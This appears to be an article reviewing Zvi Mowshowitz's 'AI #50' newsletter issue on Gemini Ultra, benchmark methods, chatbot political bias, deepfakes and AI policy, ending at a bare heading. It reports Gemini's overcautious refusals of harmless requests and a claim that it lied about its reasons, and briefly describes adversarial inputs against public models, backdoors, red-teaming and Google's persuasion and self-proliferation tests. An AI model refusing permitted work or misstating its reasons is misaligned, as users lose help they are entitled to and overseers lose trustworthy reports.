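# "AI #50: The Most Dangerous Thing": Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundup of 8 February 2024

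## The newsletter and the week it covered

"AI #50: The Most Dangerous Thing" is an issue of a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He published it on 8 February 2024 on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. The title comes from a remark by Donald Trump. The opening pages review Gemini Ultra, a model that Google put on sale that day, and the rest is a digest of the week's news with Mowshowitz's opinions on most of it.

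Mowshowitz studied mathematics at Columbia University and first became known as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He was elected to its Hall of Fame in 2007. He has also worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and in the gambling industry, and he co-founded MetaMed, a medical research firm that closed in 2015. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose movement that grew up around blogs on reasoning and probability and worried about advanced AI well before most people did. His newsletter reflects his trading background. In *AI #57*, he gave his own probabilities for nearly all of the eight predictions that a commentator called Janus had made about the effects of a new model. Issue 50 links to a prediction market on whether he would buy an Apple headset.

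Mowshowitz told new readers that the series covers everything that happens in AI, from its current uses to the dangers that future systems might pose to humanity. The series is still running. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) appeared on 3 December 2026, 147 weeks and 147 issues after number 50, with many of the same headings.

### How an issue is built

Those headings organize every issue, and number 50 has 19 of them. Two near the top use Mowshowitz's phrase "mundane utility", meaning the everyday usefulness of present AI as opposed to its long-run effects. One collects cases where a large language model helped somebody, and the other collects cases where it didn't. A large language model, or LLM, is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and write. Other headings cover jobs, regulation, rhetoric, deepfakes and alignment. Deepfakes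 are audio, video or images that AI makes or alters to show a real person saying or doing something they didn't. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Towards the end, Mowshowitz separates people who worry about AI killing everyone from those who worry less. The worry is about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

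An item usually consists of a link, a summary or quotation, and Mowshowitz's verdict. Under jobs, for example, he mentions a paper that found LLMs better than human lawyers at reviewing contracts, at a 99.97% lower cost. He comments that everyone keeps predicting legal barriers to such savings, but the barriers keep failing to appear. He responds more briefly to a startup's claim to have the strongest freely downloadable model, saying he presumes that a company which advertises its test scores has gamed the tests.

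Mowshowitz gives no verdict on some items and spends several pages on a few. Under a separate heading, he replies point by point to an essay on AI and cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin considered using an AI model as a judge inside an automatic contract and saw a dilemma. If the model is secret, nobody can check how it rules, but if it is public, an attacker can practise on a private copy until some input fools it, then use that input on the real one. Mowshowitz thought even this was too hopeful, because a model may also contain backdoors and odd behaviour that nobody intended, and mistakes are unacceptable in a system whose rulings are final.

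OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and almost a year later no rival had clearly passed it. Google had announced its Gemini family in December 2023 but had held back the largest version. Mowshowitz estimated that he now used an LLM about half the time when he would once have searched Google, though he thought most people hardly used one. OpenAI was reportedly still working on programs that could operate a user's computer. In late March, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had narrowly passed GPT-4 on Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between the answers of competing models.

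### Base models and the politics of chatbots

A short item on political bias depends on the distinction between base models and fine-tuned models, which also matters for much else in the issue. Developers make a chatbot in stages. They first train a model on a huge collection of web documents, which produces a base model. It continues text well but is awkward to use, since it often ignores instructions and may carry on from a question without answering it. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training favours the kind they rate highly. Almost everyone who has used an LLM has used one that went through these later stages.

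David Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 such chat models, running each test ten times per model. On the Political Compass Test, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.7 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones, which is left and libertarian. Only one of the 11 tests, the Nolan Test, classed most of them as centrist. Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which scored close to the centre.

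Mowshowitz concluded that the bias arises during fine-tuning. He suggested that raters reliably want to hear left-libertarian answers, so a company's owner gets a left-libertarian model whether or not the owner likes it.

The evidence for the base models is thinner than this suggests. Their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those Rozado got by picking answers at random. They failed to give a usable answer 42% of the time, against 11% for the chat models. GPT-4 failed on a third of its attempts, but often because it refused to answer on the ground that it had no political preferences. Rozado used software to match each reply to one of the permitted answers. When he checked a sample by hand, he agreed with the software 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% for base models. Incoherent answers also put a test-taker in the middle of the chart, just as moderate answers do. Rozado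 called this part of the result suggestive but inconclusive. He left open the possibility that the lean comes from the web text and only becomes visible once fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions.

A year later, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) tried other measures. He compared the models' phrasing with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified the policies they recommended, and scored how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. On all three measures the base models leaned left, though much less than the chat models did. The base models' text is still noisy, which may partly explain why their lean looked milder. Fine-tuning probably strengthens a lean already present from the initial training, which would make Mowshowitz's account mostly right but too simple.

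He had better support for his claim that anyone who wants a right-wing or left-wing model can easily have one. Rozado had built both, using about 32,000 snippets of text for the right-wing one.

### One item worked through: a forecast of AGI

Under "Quiet Speculations", Mowshowitz quoted a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had revised a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mowshowitz did not name the scientist, but the words and figures come from a blog post by Alex Irpan (2024), who works on robot learning. Irpan defines AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In August 2020 he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. In January 2024 he changed this to 10% by 2028 and 25% by 2035, and left the 2045 and 2070 figures unchanged.

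In a two-sentence comment, Mowshowitz wrote that the update seemed "implausible in its details", perhaps the product of several separate lines of thought, and that it got weirder the more he considered it. He did not calculate yearly rates in the post. Spreading the probability evenly within each interval gives the following, in percentage points per year.

| Interval | Forecast of 2020 | Forecast of 2024 |
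|---|---|---|
| From the forecast to 2028 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 2028 to 2035 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 2035 to 2045 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 2045 to 2070 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The new forecast moves fifteen percentage points of probability from the years 2035 to 2045 into earlier years, and leaves the years after 2045 unchanged. Its curve is less strange than the old one, in which the yearly chance jumped sixfold in 2035 for no obvious reason. The new yearly chance is nearly flat until 2045. Under the new forecast, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived already, rises gently from about 2.6% before 2035 to 4% and then to 6%.

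The change from one curve to the other is harder to defend. Irpan reasons from two hypotheses. Either scaling up current methods is enough for AGI, in which case it comes fairly soon, or it isn't, and the field must wait for new ideas. He says the evidence since 2020 favours the first. He had once sketched a path to early AGI in which a popular app pays for ever larger models, judged it unlikely, and then watched it happen. But if the faster hypothesis has become more probable, the chance of AGI by 2045 should rise too.

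Suppose Irpan had given scaling a 40% chance of being enough, with an 80% chance of AGI by 2045 if it was and 30% if it wasn't, for a total of 50%. Raising the 40% to 50% brings the total to 55%. To get back to 50%, he would have to cut the 30% to 20%, which means expecting a longer wait than before if scaling fails. He may believe that, or the good news may have mostly affected timing within the fast scenario, or 50% may be a round number that he didn't change for a shift of a few points. Mowshowitz was therefore right to detect more than one calculation behind the figures, but "implausible" is too strong for a forecast that one extra assumption would make consistent. He did not say which number he would change.

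Later forecasts suggest that the early figures were the ones that needed raising. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate (Digg, November 2026, "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot"). "Minimal AGI" is presumably a lower bar than Irpan's 95% of valuable work, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is very wide. Forecasters in general have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little.

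### Two podcasts and the cost of speed

Mowshowitz had been glad that the week was quiet until Google's launch, because two podcasts had taken up much of his time. He wrote a long post on each. One was Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, which Mowshowitz recommended to everybody. The other was a debate between Guillaume Verdon, who argues under the pseudonym "Based Beff Jezos" for building AI as fast as possible, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company and thinks that doing so may well kill us. Mowshowitz found the debate long and circular, though it contained real arguments, and advised most readers to read his summary instead.

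Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen about present-day AI but disagreed about what comes after. On a third podcast, in which Cowen discussed ChatGPT with Dan Shipper, Cowen repeated that one of the biggest risks from AI is that it will give terrorists good management advice, and he did not expect AI to alter the fundamentals of economics within a decade. In his notes on the episode, Mowshowitz took this to assume that AI would fizzle and never get much better than a capable adviser. But he also drew a concern from the terrorism remark. If decent people usually win because they trust each other and run things better, and because humans at every step can notice and punish bad actors, then automating those steps removes part of the advantage. This does not refute Cowen's forecast, which depends on how capable the systems become, a question Mowshowitz does not argue in the notes.

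The same notes contain an arithmetic slip of the kind a weekly deadline encourages. Cowen and Shipper had suspected that a figure of 1,000% inflation over 50 years in ancient Rome was fabricated chatbot output. Mowshowitz replied that the figure was not so crazy because it was "something like 12% a year", then accepted an estimate of 3% to 5% a year from Perplexity, an AI search engine, as more likely. But 1,000% over 50 years is about 4.9% a year, which is within Perplexity's range. Inflation of 12% a year for that long would multiply prices nearly 290 times.

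Mowshowitz has since had to ration his attention more openly. *AI #156 Part 2*, from early 2026, opened with a list of new models and disputes that he was putting off, and in December he postponed his full account of a discovery in cryptography until the situation was clearer.

In February 2024 Mowshowitz did not wait to comment on a story from India, where an AI was said to be declaring living people dead and so stopping their pensions. The passage he quoted was about PPP, the state of Haryana's family identity database. Haryana's chief minister had admitted in August 2023 that 44,050 of the 63,353 people whose old-age pensions the state had halted based on PPP data were in fact eligible. Mowshowitz doubted that this was AI, writing that it "sounds more like a database?" His doubt is reasonable on the quoted facts, since a wrong entry in an ordinary record would be enough to stop a payment.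 He then presumed, without offering evidence, that local officials were trying hard to get people off the rolls, and said he could not tell from the article what caused the errors. He still put the item under "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", although nothing in it pointed to a language model.

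## Gemini Ultra: what Google released and how the post judged it

On 8 February 2024 Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini, released a phone app, and began selling access to its largest model, Ultra 1.0, under the name Gemini Advanced. The subscription cost $19.99 a month after two free months and was available in more than 150 countries, but only in English (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). The free version used a smaller model, Pro 1.0, and already worked in over 40 languages. The launch came just before Mowshowitz's deadline, but he had been trying the product before its release.

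Hsiao, a Google vice president, wrote that outside raters in blind comparisons preferred Gemini Advanced to the leading alternatives. The announcement did not name the alternatives or give the margin. *How Good Is Google Gemini Advanced?*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, said the comparisons were similar to the public Arena ranking but criticized Google's comparisons for having no transparency.

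Hsiao mentioned extensive safety checks, including red-teaming, in which outsiders attacked the model to find its faults. Google had also refined the model with fine-tuning and RLHF. *Gemini*, the technical report by Google's Gemini Team (2023), which Google updated for the launch, gives more detail. Inside the company, 164 testers in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries and conversations. Independent groups had access to a December 2023 version of Ultra for several weeks and designed their own tests, mostly with the safety filters on. They did not get the model's weights or the base model, so they could not test how Ultra would behave without its safety training. Google's red team found weaknesses across its content policies even without trying very hard, but the report does not include the attacks' success rate.

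### How Ultra scored 90% on MMLU

Google's best-known claim for Ultra dated from December 2023, when the first version of the *Gemini* paper presented the model as the first to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including law, biology and history. The exam's creators put expert performance at 89.8%. Ultra scored 90.04%, and GPT-4 scored 87.29%.

To get this score, Google had the model answer each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. If enough of the 32 agreed, the most common answer counted. Otherwise Google used the answer that the model rated most likely without writing out its reasoning. Google set the threshold for agreement by testing values on a separate set of questions.

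Google also reported simpler methods. In the simplest one, the model gets five sample questions with answers and then answers a new question once.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Single most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority vote among 32 answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Majority vote if enough agree, otherwise the single most likely answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

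Ultra leads only in the last row. The method in that row differs from plain voting only on questions where the 32 answers disagreed, so Ultra's extra five points must all come from those questions, where its quick answer was right more often than its vote. GPT-4 gained nothing from falling back on its quick answer. Google did report both models on the same method, and it published the less flattering numbers too. But the headline score mostly shows that this procedure suited Ultra, and a subscriber who asks a question gets a single answer rather than one selected from 32.

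Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on the other eight text tests in *Gemini* was often small. It was a point or less on four of them, including competition mathematics and translation, and more than seven points on one programming test. Ultra lost by more than seven points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The team found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages matching HellaSwag's training questions would have raised Ultra to 96%, above GPT-4, but to their credit they reported the lower figure. The experiment supports Mowshowitz's suspicion of advertised test scores, which he expressed elsewhere in the issue.

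### Two reviews on launch day

Mowshowitz did not mention MMLU in his review. He wrote that the "base model" seemed better than GPT-4, presumably meaning the underlying model, since Google offered subscribers only the fine-tuned version. He thought Gemini Ultra was excellent for explanations, factual questions, instructions and code, and he liked the button that searches Google for sources. His praise for its code probably rests on little evidence, because a few paragraphs later he says he hadn't noticed GPT-4's reported laziness at programming because he had not been asking for code.

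He also had many complaints. Gemini lacked ChatGPT's custom instructions and user-built chatbots (GPTs). He couldn't predict when it would have information about recent events. Its connections to other Google services were useful when they worked but made several mistakes. It produced images at only 512 by 512 pixels and lacked information about that limit. His biggest complaint was the refusals, which he called graceful but frequent. Often he wanted Gemini to do something and it gave him instructions for doing it himself.

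Gemini Advanced still became Mowshowitz's default for most queries. He planned to pay for ChatGPT as well and was unsure which he would keep if he could have only one. His uncertainty makes sense because ChatGPT could do the things that Gemini refused to do or had no settings for. He printed no prompts or answers, so readers had to trust his comparison.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School and writes about using AI, published a review the same day, after more than a month of early access. In *Google's Gemini Advanced*, Mollick (2024) gave examples and called Gemini "clearly a GPT-4 class model", but no better than GPT-4 overall. He found GPT-4 more sophisticated at using code and better at some hard verbal tasks, such as writing a sestina, a poem with a strict pattern of repeated end-words. Gemini was better at explanations and at working with search. He too kept using both models.

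Mollick had to change his prompts for making a chatbot act as a tutor, because Gemini kept helping students when they were supposed to struggle with the problem. Mowshowitz, by contrast, found that Gemini did too little. Both may have been seeing the same behavior, since a model that explains things at every opportunity will spoil an exercise for a student and annoy somebody who just wants the job finished.

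Mollick found that the two models refused different things, and he did not rank either as stricter. Gemini wrote dark fiction more readily, but it refused to explain how nuclear bombs work through Taylor Swift's albums, which GPT-4 did. Mowshowitz's complaint therefore seems to depend partly on what he happened to ask. On whether Ultra beat GPT-4, Mollick's verdict of "roughly equal" fits the test scores better.

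### Refusals and missing probabilities

Google trained some of this caution into the model on purpose. *Gemini* describes about 20 types of harm, from hate speech to unfounded medical advice, for which the team collected risky requests and trained the model on safe responses. It acknowledges that a flat refusal is harmless but doesn't help anybody. Its example of progress is a request for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard wrote the page, while the newer Gemini called the idea ethically questionable and advised the user to do thorough research using reliable scientific sources. Google labelled the newer response "safer and more helpful".

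The user didn't get a web page. Seven weeks after issue 50, Mowshowitz wrote that an AI should be able to supply an argument for a flat Earth to anyone who asks. Google had some reason to object to this request, since the user wanted the site to look credible and not just the argument itself. But the response closely fits his description of Gemini, because it politely gives advice instead of what the user requested.

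He most missed probability estimates, which were a large part of what he wanted from an LLM. Gemini's answers acknowledged uncertainty, but he could hardly ever get it to guess. He compared it to a doctor who says "it could be cancer" but won't tell the patient whether the chance is 1% or 99%.

The doctor's statement is true at every one of those figures, so it is useless for making a decision. Suppose the downsides of a biopsy, counting money, pain and risk, add up to a twentieth of the benefit of catching a cancer early. The biopsy is then worth having if the chance of cancer is above 5%, so a patient at 10% should have it and one at 1% should not. Even a rough guess of "somewhere between 10% and 30%" is enough to show that the biopsy is worth having. People can also check a forecaster's numbers later, by seeing whether the things rated at 10% happen about one time in ten.

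A number can also mislead if the model picks it more or less at random. Mowshowitz assumed that Gemini often knew far more than he did and could have made a good guess. That seems likely for many questions, but he gave no evidence that its guesses would have been accurate.

The reluctance may be a side effect of training the models not to make up facts. The Gemini Team wanted its models to say when a question has no answer, such as one based on a false premise. On a test of such questions, this training took the developer version of the smaller Pro model from 0% to 69% correct. A question about the chance of rain next Tuesday has no certain answer but does have a good estimate, and a model could easily learn to treat both kinds of question alike. The test did not cover Ultra or the chat product, so this is only a plausible explanation.

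### The suspended images and the forecast

Mowshowitz expected Gemini to stay fairly locked down and hard to customise, but very good at normal cases, at least until OpenAI released GPT-5. He gave no probability for this, though his review faults Gemini for not giving probabilities. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the same day Mollick reviewed it in *One Useful Thing*, so the forecast covered 18 months.

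Within two weeks, on 20 February, users began posting pictures in which Gemini had changed the race of historical figures. Fortune (2024) described examples ranging from colonial figures to the pope. On 22 February Google suspended Gemini's generation of all images of people.

Image models tend to produce the most common version of whatever the user asks for. Developers often correct this by adding words to the request before the model receives it. Some users exposed the practice by asking for a medieval English king holding a sign, and the added words appeared on the sign. Mowshowitz thought the correction reasonable for an open request, such as a person walking a dog, but not when the user or the historical setting had already settled what the image should show. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, made the same distinction the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong.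 We'll do better*. Raghavan also wrote that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless requests.

Mowshowitz praised Google for shutting the feature down quickly, but he wrote that Google had released an obviously misaligned frontier model, and that the same kind of mistake could be catastrophic in a more powerful system. Raghavan's account weakens the first claim. The pictures came from a separate model, Imagen 2, and Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so the episode is weak evidence about the alignment of Ultra itself. It is better evidence of a gap in Google's testing, which missed a fault that ordinary requests brought out. Early reviewers missed it too. Mowshowitz had tried the image generator and complained about the size of the pictures, and Mollick had wrongly praised it as a native ability of Gemini.

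The text model provided more direct evidence for the forecast. In a second post, Mowshowitz collected refusals that users had reported and tried some of them himself. Gemini had advised on an Ethereum staking operation but not on Bitcoin mining, and it had reportedly argued against having children but refused to argue for it. When he asked it to argue for having children, it answered poorly but did not refuse. Google was fixing examples as they spread, and people share the worst answers they get, so his collection cannot show how common the problem was. He acknowledged that many examples might not replicate and that one attempt to measure Gemini's overall politics had found nothing so bad. But he no longer called the refusals graceful, and he now accused Gemini of lying about its reasons for them.

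The forecast therefore did well at first, but less well on customisation, because in August 2024 Google gave paying users Gems, its version of GPTs, and began to let them make images of people again. The forecast's terms "fairly locked down" and "normal cases" are too vague to score for the remaining year.

A week after launching Ultra 1.0, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a smaller model of similar quality that could read far longer documents. In May 2024 it replaced Ultra with 1.5 Pro in Gemini Advanced. Mowshowitz had written in late March that he now mostly used Claude 3 Opus day to day, so Gemini had been his default for seven weeks at most.

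### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Google also tested whether its models could help cause large-scale harm, and *Gemini* summarizes the results. Ultra solved entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with ones that needed longer planning. Agents built on the models were far from completing most of the tasks that involved acquiring resources and improving themselves. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophe.

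When Google published fuller results in March 2024, Mowshowitz noticed that Ultra was in many ways less persuasive than the smaller Pro, and asked how a clearly stronger model could do worse. One of the researchers replied that the persuasion scores depended heavily on things other than ability. In one test the model had to get a person to click a link, and repeating the request worked surprisingly well. The researcher guessed that Ultra may have scored lower because it was subtler.

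Mowshowitz also wrote that Pro had done better on five of the nine self-proliferation tasks, which cover acquiring resources and self-improvement. He had misread a graph on which lower was better, and the right number was four. On all four, both models were so far from succeeding that the researcher put little weight on the difference. The reply explains what had puzzled him, but it also means that a low persuasion score was weak evidence that a model could not persuade people.

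Google's later models did much better on the harder technical tests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a successor, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's thresholds for critical capabilities. But the model's hacking ability had risen enough for Google to test it more often and speed up work on safeguards. On two machine-learning research tasks, the model's best attempts beat the best solutions by human experts.

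## Trump's remark, deepfakes and the work of governments

Maria Bartiromo, a host on Fox Business, asked Trump about central bank digital currency, electronic money that a central bank would issue directly. He called it very dangerous because your account might be empty one day. He then brought up AI, which he called "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything". The Washington Times (2024) quoted the interview on 2 February, two days before it was due to air.

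Trump's example was a deepfake video of him promoting a product he had never endorsed. He said even experts couldn't tell the difference and that something had to be done fast, but he did not say what. Deepfakes were topical because in January a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had told people in New Hampshire not to vote.

Mowshowitz printed the quotation, let readers guess the speaker, and called the words wise. He thought Trump was exactly right that nobody knows what to do and that there may be no solution, though he presumed that Trump had no idea of existential risk. His praise depends on applying Trump's words about deepfakes to that risk, which Trump hadn't mentioned. Mowshowitz wrote in the same issue that faked audio and video did not seem a big deal to him, so on his own view Trump was wrong about deepfakes.

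Trump returned to the subject in June 2024, when he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that a fake video of an American president announcing a missile launch could provoke a real nuclear strike, as TIME reported in *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024). Two months later he posted fake images suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. In May 2025, as president, he signed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint, but it does not cover fake endorsements.

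### The repeal of Biden's order

Mowshowitz also thought Trump would probably repeal Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI "without caring what is in it, merely because it is Biden's". The order required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government how the models worked before releasing them, according to Fortune (2025). It also addressed Trump's complaint by calling for tools to identify AI-generated images.

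The repeal was easy to predict because Trump had promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order on his first day, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He kept the promise on 20 January 2025.

His motive is harder to establish. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, and the AI order is 59th on the list. Its statement of purpose attacks diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but never mentions AI. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which told officials to review everything done under the revoked order and identify whatever stood in the way of American dominance. He repealed the order before asking about its effects, which fits Mowshowitz's guess. Even a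 sympathetic executive, Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he strongly agreed with parts of the order. He said it was too long but would not name anything harmful in it.

But Trump's side had given reasons for revoking the order. Trump had tied his Iowa pledge to censorship. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) quotes the 2024 Republican platform, which said that the order imposed "radical leftwing ideas" on AI development. The article also describes the duty to share details about risky models as controversial. Trump initially kept another of Biden's AI orders, issued on 14 January 2025 to support building data centers. It is not among the 78, and it stayed in force until July. Trump's opposition to Biden was therefore not quite enough to explain which orders he revoked, though Mowshowitz was right that nobody weighed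 the earlier AI order clause by clause before revoking it.

Trump did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. This restores part of what he had repealed, but makes it voluntary.

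### Trump on AI in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump told reporters "We can put guardrails," but he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In two posts a day later, on 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, an Associated Press story).

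On 29 September Trump announced an accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. In a CBS interview that Reuters covered in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on his next words. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". If he said "robust", he was taking back much of what he had told CBS, whereas "globalist"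 would mean he was rejecting international rules, which is compatible with guardrails at home.

Trump's position on China changed much less. He had told Paul in 2024 that America had to take the lead over China, and he gave the same reason in September and November 2026. Mowshowitz presumed that Trump had no idea of existential risk, but by September 2026 Trump knew the claim well enough to reject it.

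### Deepfakes, fraud and elections

Issue 50 covers a deepfake scam in which a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with someone who appeared to be the company's chief financial officer. The worker had been suspicious, but recognized the people on the call. Mowshowitz had doubted the story at first, but by the time of the issue he presumed it was real. In May 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that it was the victim.

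He expected more such frauds, but he was not worried about deepfakes in politics. He argued that the demand there is for low-quality fakes. People who are inclined to believe a lie already believe it, and others can spot a fake or notice somebody else spotting it, so better fakes change little. He predicted that worries about the 2024 election would prove overblown, though he could imagine trouble from faked claims of election fraud.

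The Arup case is compatible with this argument. Quality matters more to a thief, who has to convince one particular person with every reason to be careful, than to a propagandist, who can target people willing to believe. But the case weakens the idea that sceptical people can spot a fake, because the worker was sceptical and still paid. Mowshowitz's argument therefore depends more on other people exposing the fake, which they can do with a public video but not with a private call.

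The critics he quoted weren't very worried about deepfakes either. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called them a distraction from surveillance advertising, which lets campaigns aim messages at narrow groups. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as Davidad, ranked fake audio and video a distant third among AI's threats to democratic debate, with personalized misleading advertisements second and bots that fake a cause's popularity first. Mowshowitz replied that all sides can buy targeted advertisements, which might leave voters better informed, and that polls make it easy to check whether somebody is really popular. He thought the main threat to democracy came from future systems that would threaten everything else too.

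His forecast about the election held up. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections. Half were not meant to deceive. For the deceptive ones, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. They cited a count by the News Literacy Project in which cheap fakes, such as clips with a false caption, were about seven times as common as AI-made ones. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably affected the US election result, but warned that there was too little data on how voters behave to be sure.

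These studies mostly cover fakes that somebody noticed, so they would miss a fake that circulated in private groups or fooled everyone. They are good evidence that there was no flood of damaging deepfakes, but weaker evidence that no single fake mattered. Mowshowitz's aside about election fraud also held up. Shortly before the vote, videos appeared to show a man destroying ballots in Pennsylvania and an immigrant boasting of voting several times in Georgia. American officials attributed both to Russian operatives, who had staged them without deepfakes.

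Mowshowitz's answer to Dalrymple about bots has held up less well. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election after trailing far behind in most polls. Romanian intelligence described a coordinated campaign to promote him on TikTok, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. AI was not central to the campaign, and how much of his support it produced is still disputed. But Mowshowitz had relied on polls as the easy check, and they had missed Georgescu's rise.

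In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Filling them with facts and claims had a much larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Dalrymple seems to have been wrong about the importance of personalization but right to worry about misleading persuasion. Mowshowitz was right that voters might get more sophisticated arguments, but they might not end up better informed. The participants had agreed to these conversations, though, and most voters will not discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot.

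Deepfakes have since become harder to spot, but they have not obviously decided elections. In October 2025, days before Ireland voted for a president, a fake news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. Sexualized images, which the argument did not cover, have done more harm. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, had produced about three million of them in 11 days. Such images humiliate the people in them even when nobody believes they are real, so the ability to spot fakes does not prevent the harm.

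### France and the AI Act

In the issue's one sentence on the European Union, Mowshowitz wrote that France had reluctantly agreed to support the AI Act but clearly intended to weaken all the useful parts as much as it could when the law was put into practice.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, and France objected to these rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had a company to protect, the Paris startup Mistral. When negotiators agreed on binding rules that December, President Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented.

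On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. Germany and Italy had already dropped their objections, and blocking the law would have taken at least four countries, so France gave up little by voting yes. France set conditions for how the EU would apply the law, asking that transparency rules not expose trade secrets and that the duties for high-risk systems not overburden companies. Mowshowitz's description is harsher than the conditions themselves, but he had grounds for suspicion because France had just tried to make the rules for models voluntary.

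The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Every developer must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act defines mainly by the computation used in training, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

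The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. On 18 November 2025 France and Germany called for a 12-month delay. The next day the Commission proposed a longer one in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
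|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

France pushed to soften the Act after voting for it, as Mowshowitz expected. But Germany did too, and both had a practical argument because the standards were late. The delay also did not affect the rules most relevant to the dangers he writes about, those for the most powerful models.

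### The safety institutes and Britain's money

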